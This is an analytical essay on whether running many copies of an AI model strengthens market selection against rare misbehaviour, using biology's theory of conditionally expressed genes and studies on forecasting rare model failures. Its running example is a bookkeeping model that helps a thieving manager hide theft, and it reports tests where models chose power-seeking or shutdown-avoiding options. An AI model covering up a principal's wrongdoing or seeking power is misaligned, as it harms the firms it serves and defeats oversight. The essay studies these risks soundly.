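# Whether running many copies of an AI model strengthens selection on its rarely triggered behaviour

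## The claim that many copies strengthen selection

Developers of AI models compete for buyers, and the models that buyers prefer fund their developers' next ones. Some writers treat this competition as a kind of natural selection. On their view, behaviour becomes more common among AI models over the years if it wins buyers and rarer if it loses them. Such selection is easy to picture for price, speed or accuracy, which every buyer encounters every day, but much less clear for behaviour that a model shows only in unusual situations.

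Suppose many firms use the same model for bookkeeping, and each running copy discovers about once every ten years that the manager instructing it is stealing from the firm. One model would alert somebody, while a rival model that is equally good at bookkeeping would help the manager hide the theft. A firm that runs a single copy for a year has roughly a one-in-ten chance of encountering this situation, so it will probably never learn which kind of model it bought. With a million copies running, the situation comes up about 100,000 times a year, or about 270 times a day.

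The worry starts with a single firm. Two models that keep the books equally well will sell equally well, whatever each would do about the manager. A developer who spends money on good conduct in that one situation gets no extra sales for it, so competition doesn't select for or against the behaviour. A biological theory of traits that only a few of their carriers express at any one time makes this worry more precise.

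One reply is that selection should be assessed across all the copies together rather than at a single firm. If each copy behaves this way once in a decade, the million copies will produce the behaviour every day. On this view, failures that frequent will lose the model customers, so competition will select against the behaviour after all.

There is good support for the part of the claim that says rare behaviour will appear more often across many copies. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day, so a failure that never appeared in testing may still appear in use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about outputs so unlikely that testers have little chance of seeing one. But Jones and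 colleagues aim to help developers forecast such failures and patch them early, which is a separate matter from how the failures affect a model's sales.

More frequent failures may not strengthen selection. A failure affects selection only if it changes what people buy or what developers build or withdraw. If a copy hides a theft well, its owners have nothing to act on. Owners who do find out may keep the model because it does the rest of its job well, and they may tell nobody. A million copies also do a million times the ordinary work of one copy, and buyers pay for that work. Sales therefore grow along with failures, and the daily count of failures does not show whether they matter more relative to sales than before.

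### What selection among models requires

A *copy*, or instance, is one running session or agent of a model. Few copies run for close to ten years, so it makes sense to count rates per *copy-year*, which can be one copy running for a year or twelve running for a month each. A *rare trigger* is a situation, like the discovery of the theft, that a copy seldom meets and in which the behaviour in question can show. A model version's *fleet* is all the copies of it that run in a given period, and N is the fleet's size, a million in the example. A *model line* is a developer's succession of versions, and is the unit that gains or loses market share.

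Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that market competition will act on AI systems as natural selection acts on organisms. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that his argument relies on three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect success. These conditions don't mention genes, and the textbook section *Evolutionary Pressures* applies them directly to AI. Models vary, later models keep some traits of earlier ones through learning or direct copying, and people make more copies of models that seem useful. Hendrycks concluded that firms and governments trying to beat their rivals will adopt agents that deceive, seek power and observe weak moral constraints. One can accept the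 three conditions without accepting this conclusion. Each condition has specific requirements when applied to a rarely triggered behaviour.

Variation requires model lines to differ in what they would do when the rare trigger occurs. If every model on the market would help the thieving manager, an angry buyer who switches only moves their money to another model that would do the same.

Persistence means that the behaviour must carry over from version to version. Buyers who abandon a developer over its third version make the behaviour rarer in future only if the fourth version would have behaved the same way. Developers can check everyday traits such as accuracy at each release, but a behaviour that no test brings out could vanish or come back during retraining for some other purpose without anyone noticing.

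A behaviour can also disappear without any line of models losing buyers. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, in which people select among existing models or agents, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. (Lamarck was a naturalist who held that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life.) A developer who hears of the cover-ups and trains them out of the next version is doing something closer to Lamarckian evolution.

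The last condition, that success must depend on the trait, is the hardest for rare behaviour to meet. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates models that each hold a set of beliefs. Each belief has one value for how well evaluators receive it and another for how much good or harm it does in the world. A model's test score is an average over the beliefs that the test questions activate. Models with higher scores leave more descendants, on the assumption that people use well-received models more often. A belief that no question activates therefore has no effect on the score, but its good or harm to the world still counts in full.

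Eicher first varied how strongly reproduction depended on the scores. In the simplest version of the simulation, this barely affected the final share of deceptive beliefs, meaning those that score well and do harm, which stayed between 19% and 21%. Raising the correlation between a belief's score and its real value from zero to one, however, cut the share from about 35% to nothing. Eicher drew the beliefs from an assumed statistical distribution, so the figures describe no actual market, but they illustrate the reasoning behind the doubt that selecting harder on a score reduces harm the score fails to reflect.

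### Why selection does not act among copies of one model

A million copies of a model are clones rather than a population of competitors, because they all run on the same weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model responds. Two copies may still act differently, because a model's output is partly random and buyers give their copies different instructions and tools. These differences don't change the weights from which the next copy starts. If a firm catches its copy helping the thief and shuts it down, the replacement has the same weights and the same disposition. Shutting down ten thousand such copies therefore leaves the rest of the fleet exactly as likely to fail as before. Boudry and Friederich count copying without any source of variation among the marginal cases of natural selection, and give most computer viruses as their example.

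Selection among copies can occur if they differ in something heritable. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with such copies. In each run, twenty agents answered arithmetic questions for pay over 25 rounds. All used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Bankrupt agents left the market, and each replacement received a reworded version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew the payment rules or got any feedback.

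In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged them for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced and did not penalise mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In a control that removed agents at random, accuracy drifted from 38% to 67%, a change that was not statistically significant over ten runs. Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the control.

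In this experiment, the prompts evolved while the underlying model stayed the same throughout. Firms might in time discard prompts that lead to trouble, so selection within a single fleet could change behaviour that depends on the prompt, but not a disposition in the weights that all copies share whatever their prompts. The experiment also provides no evidence about rare triggers, because every agent did arithmetic in every round and the market rules acted on its balance immediately.

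One of its results does bear on rare behaviour. Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though no rule there put a price on accuracy, because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. A rarely triggered behaviour might likewise become more or less common because it is correlated with something buyers see every day. Such a change could happen even if the trigger never occurred, and it would not depend on the number of copies.

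Selection on dispositions in the weights therefore has to act between model lines, and the million bookkeeping copies count as only one competitor. When there are few competitors, luck also plays a large part in which one comes out ahead. Pilgrim and colleagues showed this in their random-removal condition, where no prompt had an advantage. After 25 rounds, the leading lineage made up 32% of the agents on average, compared with the 5% it would have had under an equal split among the twenty founders. So a model line may lose ground for reasons unrelated to what its copies did.

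### Natural selection or breeding

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions. But they argue against Hendrycks that these conditions are minimal, and that a process can satisfy them while having little else in common with evolution in the wild. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that compares evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully copying works and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on chance. AI development differs from the standard biological case on several of these dimensions. Companies take ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. Engineers make large redesigns, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which variations to try and which models to release.

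Boudry and Friederich argue that domestication, in which humans control reproduction, is a better comparison. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Such breeding meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness. They say that when Hendrycks infers that selection will favour selfish AI, he relies on a feature of blind selection that breeding lacks. They do not claim that domesticated AI must be safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select its systems for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks about one scenario, in which AI systems escape human control, copy themselves and compete for resources. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a further round of this dispute from 2026, between Boudry and the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry with the AI researcher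 Luc Steels. They note that there is little concrete evidence on when and how selection will occur.

If selection on AI models works like breeding, a developer with foresight does not need many copies and does not have to wait for the market. It can stage the theft in a test, see what one copy does and retrain the model. But a breeder can select only for traits the breeder knows about. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and behaviour triggered once in a decade is hardly visible to a developer who has not thought to look for it.

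### Who does the selecting

If people do the selecting, the result depends on which people. *Selectors* are those whose decisions change how widely a model line is used. Buyers can renew a contract or switch to a rival, developers can retrain or withdraw a model, and regulators can forbid a use, demand tests before release or make somebody liable for damage. They can respond to a rare event only after learning of it, and they may want different things. In the bookkeeping example, the thieving manager may also be the person who chooses the software. If so, every successful cover-up gives the manager a reason to keep the model, and more events would strengthen selection in favour of the bad behaviour.

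Aviation, which Boudry and Friederich discuss, is probably the best precedent for the many-copies reply. Crashes are very rare for any one traveller, but there are enough of them across the industry to learn from. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for market share. Boudry and Friederich credit passengers who cared about safety above all, companies that investigated every accident and published their safety records, better engineering, and national and international regulation. They also mention Pan Am, where the 1988 bombing of a flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and led to legal settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Rare events did affect which airlines stayed in business, but crashes are hard to hide, and institutions existed to find their causes and hold the airlines liable.

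Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from aircraft and reactors in two ways. Engineers understand aircraft and reactors far better than they understand the inside of a large neural network. Regulators can also concentrate on a reactor's specific, well-understood ways of failing, such as loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose model can go wrong in as many ways as it has uses. Boudry and Friederich still expect those many uses to bring many kinds of testing and regulation, all carried out by people with at least some foresight, and they see no reason why this should favour selfish systems. That may be a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it does less to address a trigger that none of the testers has thought of.

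## Why selection is weak on traits that are rarely expressed

When nobody tests what a model does in some rare situation, any selection on that behaviour has to come from the model's ordinary use. Biologists have a theory for the similar case of genes that matter only in certain conditions, such as a drought, or only in one sex. In *The Genetic Signature of Conditional Expression*, Van Dyken and Wade (2010) consider a gene that every member of a population carries and passes on, but that only a fraction φ expresses, or puts to use. Selection can act on the gene only in the individuals that express it. Van Dyken and Wade show that this *conditional expression* weakens selection, which allows harmful mutations to accumulate and makes it harder for useful ones to spread.

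### How rarity dilutes an advantage

The arithmetic is simplest for organisms that reproduce without sex. Suppose a population contains two types, A and B, which differ only in their version of one gene. The selection coefficient s is the proportional change in number of offspring when an individual expresses A's version. If s is −0.2, for example, an A individual that expresses the gene leaves 20% fewer offspring than a B individual. A fraction φ of the A individuals express it and leave 1 + s offspring for every one that a B individual leaves. The remaining 1 − φ leave as many as B does. The average for type A is therefore

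φ(1 + s) + (1 − φ) × 1 = 1 + φs.

Selection acts on the gene as if every carrier expressed it but the effect were only φs. If A makes up a share p of the population, the average over both types is 1 + φsp, and A's share in the next generation is p(1 + φs)/(1 + φsp). Subtracting p gives the change in one generation:

Δp = φs × p(1 − p)/(1 + φsp).

Suppose A starts with half the population and s is −0.2. If every A individual expresses the gene, A's share falls to 44.4% after one generation and below 10% after ten. If only one in a hundred expresses it, φs is −0.002, so A's share falls to 49.95% after one generation and takes about 1,100 generations to reach 10%. Each individual that expresses the gene loses as many offspring as before, but far fewer individuals express it.

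*Theoretical Predictions for Sociogenomic Data* (2016), a paper on social insects, works through the case where φ is one half because only females express the gene. Each individual has two copies of the gene. Each copy of the new version adds s to a female's fitness (her expected number of offspring, relative to others) and nothing to a male's. If p is the frequency of the new version, average fitness is 1 + 2sp among females and 1 among males, or 1 + sp overall. The new version spreads half as fast as one that has the same effect in both sexes.

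The paper distinguishes this from another discount of one half, which applies when a mother's gene affects her offspring's survival. Some of the offspring that die from the gene's effects did not inherit it, so the deaths remove it from the population less effectively. A bookkeeping model that hides thefts has a similar advantage in addition to its rarity, because the firm loses the money and the developer does not.

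Suppose firms do find out, and a firm whose copy hid a theft spends a fifth less on that model line the following year (s = −0.2). If each firm runs one copy, about one in ten meets the situation in a year (φ = 0.1). The line's sales then grow about 2% a year more slowly than those of an honest rival. This figure is the same for a thousand firms as for a million, because φ is a proportion. An everyday advantage worth 3% a year, such as a lower price, would more than offset the loss.

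### Some individuals or some generations

A trait can be rare because only a few individuals express it in every generation, or because all of them express it in only a few generations. Van Dyken and Wade find that the two patterns weaken selection by about the same amount. This holds even when the population is spread over different habitats with little migration between them.

This is because small effects add up in nearly the same way however they are distributed. If a fraction φ of individuals express the gene in every generation, the ratio of A to B is multiplied by 1 + φs each generation, or by (1 + φs)^T over T generations. If everyone expresses it in a fraction φ of the generations, the ratio changes only in those φT generations, by a factor of 1 + s each time, or (1 + s)^(φT) in total. When s is small, both totals are close to e^(φsT). With s = −0.02 and φ = 0.01, the ratio after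 1,000 generations is 81.9% of its starting value in the first case and 81.7% in the second.

The two patterns are no longer equivalent when the effect is large. If expressing the gene reduces an individual's offspring by 90%, the ratio falls over the same 1,000 generations to about one part in 8,400 under the first pattern, but to one part in ten billion under the second. Van Dyken and Wade used computer simulations to find where their approximations become inaccurate. For AI models, the first pattern resembles copies running into rare situations separately, and the second resembles an outside event reaching many copies at once.

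### When chance outweighs a small advantage

The calculations so far leave out chance. In a real population, some individuals die by accident before they can breed, so the shares of two equally fit types change randomly from one generation to the next. Biologists call this *genetic drift*. It is weaker in larger populations, where accidents tend to average out. Biologists measure how prone a population is to drift by its *effective population size*, N_e, the size of an idealised population that would drift equally fast. As a rule of thumb, selection decides the outcome when N_e × s (ignoring the sign of s) is much greater than one, and chance decides it when the product is much less than one.

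In a large enough population, selection can act on very small differences. In *A Theoretical Lower Bound for Selection on the Expression Levels of Proteins*, Price and Arkin (2016) estimate that a microbe making twice or half the best amount of a protein loses at least 0.2 × P in fitness, where P is the protein's share of all the protein in the cell. For a protein that makes up five parts per million, the minimum loss (s) is one part in a million. In a population with an effective size (N_e) of one million, N_e × s would be one, on the border between selection and chance. Most microbial genes are expressed above five parts per million, and effective populations are probably larger than a million, so they conclude that selection on twofold changes is strong. For most genes, though, they expect small changes in expression to be effectively neutral.

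With conditional expression, the effectiveness of selection depends on N_e × φs. Suppose a mutation reduces fitness by 1% in a population of 10,000 asexual organisms. If every carrier expresses it, the product is 100 and the mutation has practically no chance of spreading to the whole population. If one carrier in a hundred expresses it, the product is 1, and the standard formula gives the mutation about 31% of a neutral mutation's chance of spreading that far. In a population of one million with the same φ, the product is 100 again and the mutation is practically certain to disappear. At that φ, the average disadvantage is 0.01% in both populations, but random changes in the mutation's frequency are smaller in the larger one and so less likely to outweigh it.

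Van Dyken and Wade find that as a gene is expressed less often (as φ falls), mutations at more of its sites become effectively neutral, until some genes stop working. Retraining could gradually remove an AI model's untested good behaviour in much the same way.

The competitors among AI models are the few model lines, so the number of copies should not be used as N_e. Having many buyers averages out the luck of individual purchases, but not a delayed release or a rival's price cut, which affects a whole line at once and could easily outweigh a disadvantage of 2% a year. There is no agreed way to calculate N_e for such a market, so the comparison can only be rough.

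### Genes that an amoeba uses only when it starves

If this theory is right, genes that an organism seldom uses should show traces of weak selection in their DNA. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* (de Oliveira, Morales and colleagues, 2019) looks for these traces in *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba. Its cells live and divide separately as long as they have food. When they starve, they gather into a slug and then build a fruiting body, in which some cells die to form a stalk and others survive as spores. The amoebae go through many solitary generations before each social stage, so a gene that works only in that stage is unused most of the time.

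The researchers sequenced 47 wild strains and added 20 published genomes, for a total of 67. They identified 1,650 genes with more than 90% of their expression in the social stage and compared them with random gene sets of the same size. The social genes varied more between strains. In 79 of them, at least one strain had a mutation that adds a stop codon, which cuts the protein short. In 95% of the random sets, the number was between 46 and 72. Twelve of the social genes had partial deletions in some strains, compared with 2 to 10 in the random sets. Both counts are only slightly above the expected range, but selection normally removes this kind of damage.

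De Oliveira and colleagues also compared the reference genome with a distantly related strain from Mexico, using 5,509 shared genes. Social genes had accumulated more DNA changes than the other genes, both those that alter the encoded protein and silent ones that don't. The researchers divided the rate of protein-altering changes by the rate of silent ones. This ratio is near one when selection does not act on changes to the protein, above one when it favours them and below one when it removes them. The ratio was higher for social genes than for the others but still below one, so selection was apparently removing harmful changes from social genes too, but less effectively.

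A rival explanation is conflict between strains. When cells of different strains gather in one fruiting body, they compete to become spores, and biologists have long thought that this conflict drives rapid evolution. An arms race between strains would make proteins change faster, but it should also reduce diversity, because each winning variant replaces the others. If conflict instead kept several competing variants in circulation, the extra diversity should appear at protein-altering sites but not at silent ones, and many variants should be at intermediate frequencies. The social genes had extra diversity at both kinds of site. Their average Tajima's D, which is positive when unusually many variants are at intermediate frequencies, was −0.709. The difference from the expected value of −0.651 was not statistically significant.

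The researchers also examined 1,901 genes that might be involved in the conflict, whose activity differs between future stalk cells and future spore cells. These were unusually diverse too, but 507 of them were also among the social genes. With those 507 removed, the other genes were no more diverse than their comparison group. Removing the same 507 from the social genes did not change the social genes' diversity. This is good evidence that the extra diversity comes from rare use.

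Selection could also be weak because the amoeba hardly needs its social genes, however often it uses them. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis on conserved social genes, which are probably important, and again without the least active ones. The extra diversity remained both times, although the ratio of protein-altering to silent changes was no longer significantly raised in the conserved genes. They found the same diversity in non-social genes that were inactive at every stage they measured and that presumably work under other conditions. They named the process the Red King, after the character who sleeps through most of *Through the Looking-Glass*.

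This evidence supports the claim that rare use weakens selection, but it doesn't show that selection falls in exact proportion to φ, because the researchers sorted genes by when they are active and did not count how often wild amoebae starve.

### Genes that a plant uses in few conditions

Plants provide a broader test because they turn many genes on and off in response to heat, drought or shade. Snell-Rood, Van Dyken and colleagues argued in a review that this flexibility is inherently limited, because a gene that is active in only one environment is not under selection in the others, and the mutations it accumulates can reduce the benefit of a specialised response.

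Roberts and Josephs (2023), in *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression*, tested this idea in the small flowering plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. They collected 24,101 sequencing runs from 306 published studies, covering more than 200 experimental treatments in total. They scored each gene by how unevenly its activity was distributed across treatments, from zero for a gene equally active in all of them to one for a gene active in a single treatment. They then compared these scores with genetic variation among 1,135 natural lines of the plant, and with differences between *A. thaliana* and a related species.

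Genes with more treatment-specific activity varied more within the species at protein-altering sites, and had changed more at those sites since the two species separated. They did not show stronger signs of selection for new variants, so weak removal of harmful mutations is the likelier explanation. The association remained after Roberts and Josephs controlled for each gene's average activity, length, chemical composition and tissue specificity, and for technical differences between the studies.

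A correlation of this kind cannot show that rare use caused the weaker selection. Many other things affect how fast a protein evolves, including the gene's age and the number of other proteins its product interacts with, and their effects are hard to separate. Rare use and weaker selection could also share a cause, since a gene that does little for the plant might both lose its activity in most conditions and accumulate mutations. Laboratory treatments are also only a rough guide to what is rare in nature. A gene that responds only to heat would score as highly specialised even if wild plants needed it every summer.

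The amoeba study is stronger on these points because it covers a known life cycle and tests the main alternatives one by one. The plant study shows a similar pattern across hundreds of conditions in a very different organism.

### Parts shared with everyday traits

The dilution formula assumes that a gene does nothing in individuals that don't express the rare trait. But many genes have more than one use, and selection on the everyday use can keep a gene in working order for the rare one. There is a hint of this in horned beetles, whose males develop into different forms depending on how well they ate as larvae. According to *Epigenetic Mechanisms Underlying Developmental Plasticity in Horned Beetles*, early studies found that genes more active in one form had diverged more than genes that both forms use.

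Wang and DuBose (2025), in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, built a mathematical model of this effect. Pleiotropy is the biological term for one gene contributing to several traits. In their model, an organism has a rare trait and an everyday trait, both assembled from the same set of underlying parts. Each part has a best value, and random mutations push it away from that value. Let c be the share of a part's use that goes to the rare trait. It is one for a part that serves only the rare trait and one half for a part that serves both equally. The strength of selection holding the part near its best value is then proportional to

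φc² + (1 − c)²,

apart from a factor that is the same for every part. The first term comes from the rare trait and shrinks with φ. The second comes from the everyday trait and does not.

If the organism expresses the rare trait 1% of the time, a part that serves only that trait has a selection strength of 0.01. A part that serves both traits equally has a selection strength of 0.2525, about 25 times as much, and nearly all of that selection comes from everyday use. The benefit of sharing a part shrinks as the rare trait is expressed more often, because selection can then act on the trait directly.

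Wang and DuBose also simulated populations that went fifty generations without expressing the rare trait. When the two traits shared no parts, the rare trait deteriorated quickly. A little sharing slowed the decline considerably, and more sharing slowed it further. It made little difference whether a trait was rare because few individuals expressed it or because many generations passed between uses.

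The protection was weaker when the sharing itself could evolve, because organisms could then change how much each trait relied on each part, and the rare trait decayed faster. Wang and DuBose point out that this last prediction has hardly been tested. They assumed high mutation rates and fairly strong selection, and they left out changes in population size. In a small population, drift could override the benefit of sharing.

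Suppose, similarly, that two AI bookkeeping models would both report the thieving manager. One would do so because it tends to point out whatever looks wrong in the accounts, which buyers see every week when it flags duplicate invoices and unexplained payments. The other learned to report theft as a rule separate from its ordinary work. Buyers who value a careful bookkeeper would help to preserve the first model's general disposition, and therefore its behaviour in the rare case, but everyday sales would do nothing to preserve the second model's rule.

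A shared source helps only if everyday work and the rare situation call for the same thing. Wang and DuBose assume that they do by giving each part of their model a single best value for both traits, but this may not be true in a market. If managers prefer software that follows instructions without asking questions, the disposition that sells well is also the one that leads the software to hide the theft. Everyday selection would then favour the bad behaviour, much as it favoured wrong answers in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market.

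The analogy is also limited because developers do not change their models through small random mutations. A single round of retraining can alter many behaviours at once and separate behaviours that used to go together. For example, a developer might train a model to catch duplicate invoices with a narrow check that does the job buyers pay for, while the model's broader disposition to speak up fades. Only research on a particular model can establish whether its honesty in small matters and its honesty about a theft have the same source.

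## How often rare situations arise across copies doing different work

When everyday sales do nothing to preserve a model's good conduct, selection has to act through the rare triggers. Whether it can do so depends partly on how many triggers a fleet of copies encounters and how many buyers those triggers reach.

### Adding up events across copies

In the simplest case, copies meet rare triggers independently, so knowing when one copy met a trigger doesn't help to predict the next. The expected number of triggers in a year is then N × r, where N is the number of copies and r is the average number of triggers each copy meets per year. If each copy meets one trigger per decade on average, r is 0.1. At that rate, about 3,650 copies would together meet one trigger a day, and the million copies in the bookkeeping example would meet about 274 a day.

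The number of triggers varies around this average. If triggers are independent and each is unlikely for any one copy, their number follows a Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number, the probability of exactly k triggers is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, and the standard deviation is √λ. With 3,650 copies, λ is 1 per day, so about 37% of days have no trigger and 26% have two or more. With a million copies, λ is 274 per day and the standard deviation is about 17, so nearly every day has between 225 and 325 triggers. An outside event that put many copies in the same situation at once would make the daily count vary much more.

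If the model behaves badly with probability q when a trigger occurs, the number of failures also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean N × r × q. A million copies of a model that helps the thief one time in a hundred produce about 1,000 cover-ups a year, including any that nobody notices.

The formula also gives the number of copies at which at least one failure a year becomes likely. The chance of a year without a failure is e^(−Nrq), which drops to 5% when Nrq is 3. Reaching that point takes 30 copies of a model that always helps the thief, or 3,000 copies of one that helps one time in a hundred.

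### Running time and numbers of users

N in this formula is the average number of copies running at once, which can be far smaller than the number of customers. If a million account holders each use a model for ten minutes a day, about 6,900 copies are running on average. At the same trigger rate, they encounter about two triggers a day, not the 274 expected if a million copies ran continuously. Counting chats is misleading for the same reason, since one copy-year equals about 105,000 five-minute chats.

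Short chats may have no chance of producing the trigger. A copy that keeps a firm's books for months can notice that payments to a supplier end up in the manager's own account, but a copy that answers one question about a spreadsheet probably can't, and running more such chats doesn't change that. A copy that processes ten times as many invoices in an hour may also come across ten times as many thefts per copy-year. A trigger rate therefore applies to a particular job done at a particular pace.

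Most published figures on AI use cannot be converted into copy-years. Models process billions of queries each day, but converting that count into running time also requires the average response time. If the average were ten seconds, a billion queries a day would keep about 116,000 copies running continuously, but ten seconds is only a guess.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest sessions of Claude Code, a coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. About 11,700 sessions of 45 minutes make a copy-year, but the summary doesn't give the number of sessions, and ordinary sessions are shorter. A survey by Anthropic found that 57% of organisations use agents for work with several stages, but this figure doesn't show how many copies they run or for how long. A developer could calculate its own copy-years from records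 of when each session started and stopped. Without such records, the figure of a million bookkeeping copies is only an illustration.

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls (requests to outside software) that agents make through Anthropic's public programming interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Coding itself covers different jobs, and Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of work, including building something new, planning a change and operating software that is already running.

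The way people access a model may also affect how often its copies meet rare situations. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that 77% of business uses through the API followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% of uses on the Claude.ai website. A copy working on a task without supervision may meet triggers that a person would otherwise have dealt with.

When copies do different jobs, the expected number of triggers is the sum of N_j × r_j over all jobs j, where N_j is the number of copies in job j and r_j is the trigger rate per copy. If only 2% of a million copies keep books, they discover about five thefts a day, rather than the 274 expected if all of them did.

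### Three fleets with the same average rate

The average rate does not show which copies meet the triggers or when. Suppose three fleets each have a million copies, run for one year and average 0.1 triggers per copy-year. Each buyer runs one copy.

In the *even fleet*, every copy is equally likely to encounter a trigger. In the *concentrated fleet*, only 1,000 copies, or 0.1%, can encounter one, perhaps because they work in one sensitive industry. Each of them encounters about 100 a year. In the *delayed fleet*, no job can produce the trigger until December, when buyers start letting their copies approve payments without a human signature, so all 100,000 triggers occur that month.

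| Fleet | Triggers by the end of November | Buyers affected by then | Triggers in the whole year | Buyers affected in the whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 91,700 | 87,600 | 100,000 | 95,200 |
| Concentrated | 91,700 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Delayed | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 95,200 |

The even and concentrated fleets produce the same daily totals, because independent Poisson counts add up to a Poisson count even when their rates differ. Someone who knew only the totals could not tell whether the triggers had reached 95,200 buyers or 1,000. In the concentrated fleet, the situation comes up about twice a week for each of the 1,000 exposed buyers and never for the other 999,000.

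These numbers change if each buyer runs many copies. With 100 copies each, the fleet has 10,000 buyers. In the even fleet, each buyer meets ten triggers on average during the year, and nearly all meet at least one. In the concentrated fleet, the 1,000 exposed copies could all belong to ten buyers.

In the delayed fleet, the number of copies makes no difference for the first eleven months, because no copy encounters the rare situation during that time. If the developer replaces the model version in November, its behaviour in that situation never appears. This matters for any failure that requires powers buyers have not yet given to AI models, which may include some of the most serious failures.

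### Identical weights in different settings

The failure probability can also vary between copies. A model's response depends on its weights and its context, which is all the text the copy has received so far. A system prompt might tell one bookkeeping copy to report irregularities to the auditors and another to follow the manager's instructions. Memory adds notes from earlier sessions to the context, and tools add files, search results and error messages. A copy's tools also determine what it can do, so a copy without access to email may be unable to alert anybody. Fine-tuning, or further training on a buyer's own examples, changes the weights or adds new ones.

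Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts that gave a model a field of work, such as sales or medicine, and a personality. The model then answered questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. The researchers were looking for the rare prompts under which the model preferred that option. They warn that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

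Small differences in wording can also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used another model to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. When they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million. For the rewording most likely to produce one, it was 19%. This is an extreme case from tests on fairly small open models, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common enough that the researchers consider an estimate for a single query a poor guide to behaviour in use.

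Rates can also change while a model is in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For the median kind, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, though the difference between models was larger for the kinds that changed most. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so changes in users' requests were not the only possible cause. The researchers also observed that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

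In one experiment, fine-tuning greatly changed the probability of a rare failure while leaving ordinary behaviour much the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, a secret password and told it never to reveal it. They then fine-tuned the model in two ways. Both made the most dangerous test prompt about 40 orders of magnitude less likely to extract the password, but one changed the model's predictions in ordinary chats less than a hundredth as much as the other. That fine-tuning made the model safer, but a buyer's fine-tuning could perhaps make a rare failure more likely while changing everyday behaviour just as little.

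If copies differ both in how often they meet a rare situation and in how likely they are to fail in it, multiplying the two averages can give the wrong number of failures. Suppose a million copies are in use, and a failure means covering up a theft. Half of them each encounter an average of 0.18 thefts a year, and system prompts that demand obedience make these copies fail 10% of the time. The other half encounter 0.02 thefts a year and fail 2% of the time. Multiplying the average of 0.1 thefts per copy by the average failure probability of 6% gives 6,000 failures a year. The expected number is 9,200, because the copies that encounter the most thefts are also the most likely to cover them up.

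### Forecasting failures from a small test

A developer would like to know such rates before release, but counting failures in tests gives little information about rare ones. If 1,000 test queries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At a billion queries a day, that would mean about three million failures.

Jones and colleagues estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, p, the probability that a randomly sampled response shows the behaviour. This gives more information about the query than recording whether one response was bad. If 3 out of 500 responses to a query are harmful, p is about 0.6%. This is the failure probability q for that particular query, while the mix of queries determines how often such a query arrives. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so in most of their experiments on misuse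 they used the probability that the model assigned to a specific harmful text.

They then define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. In a deployment of n queries, the riskiest one should have an elicitation probability near Q(n). A test of 1,000 queries is enough to measure Q(100) and roughly estimate Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) must be extrapolated.

For the extrapolation, the researchers convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p. Let S be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, log S falls along a nearly straight line at high scores:

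log S = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and find the score at which S equals 1/n. This forecast score is −(log n + b)/a, and they convert it back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

A straight line here means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent of Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose Q(100) is 10^−5 and Q(1,000) is 10^−3. The exponent has gone from −5 to −3, a factor of 0.6, so the forecast is 10^−1.8, or 1.6%, for Q(10,000) and 10^−1.08, or 8.3%, for Q(100,000). Even if every query in a test had only a small chance of eliciting the behaviour, the forecast from that test can therefore be that some query in a larger deployment will elicit it fairly often.

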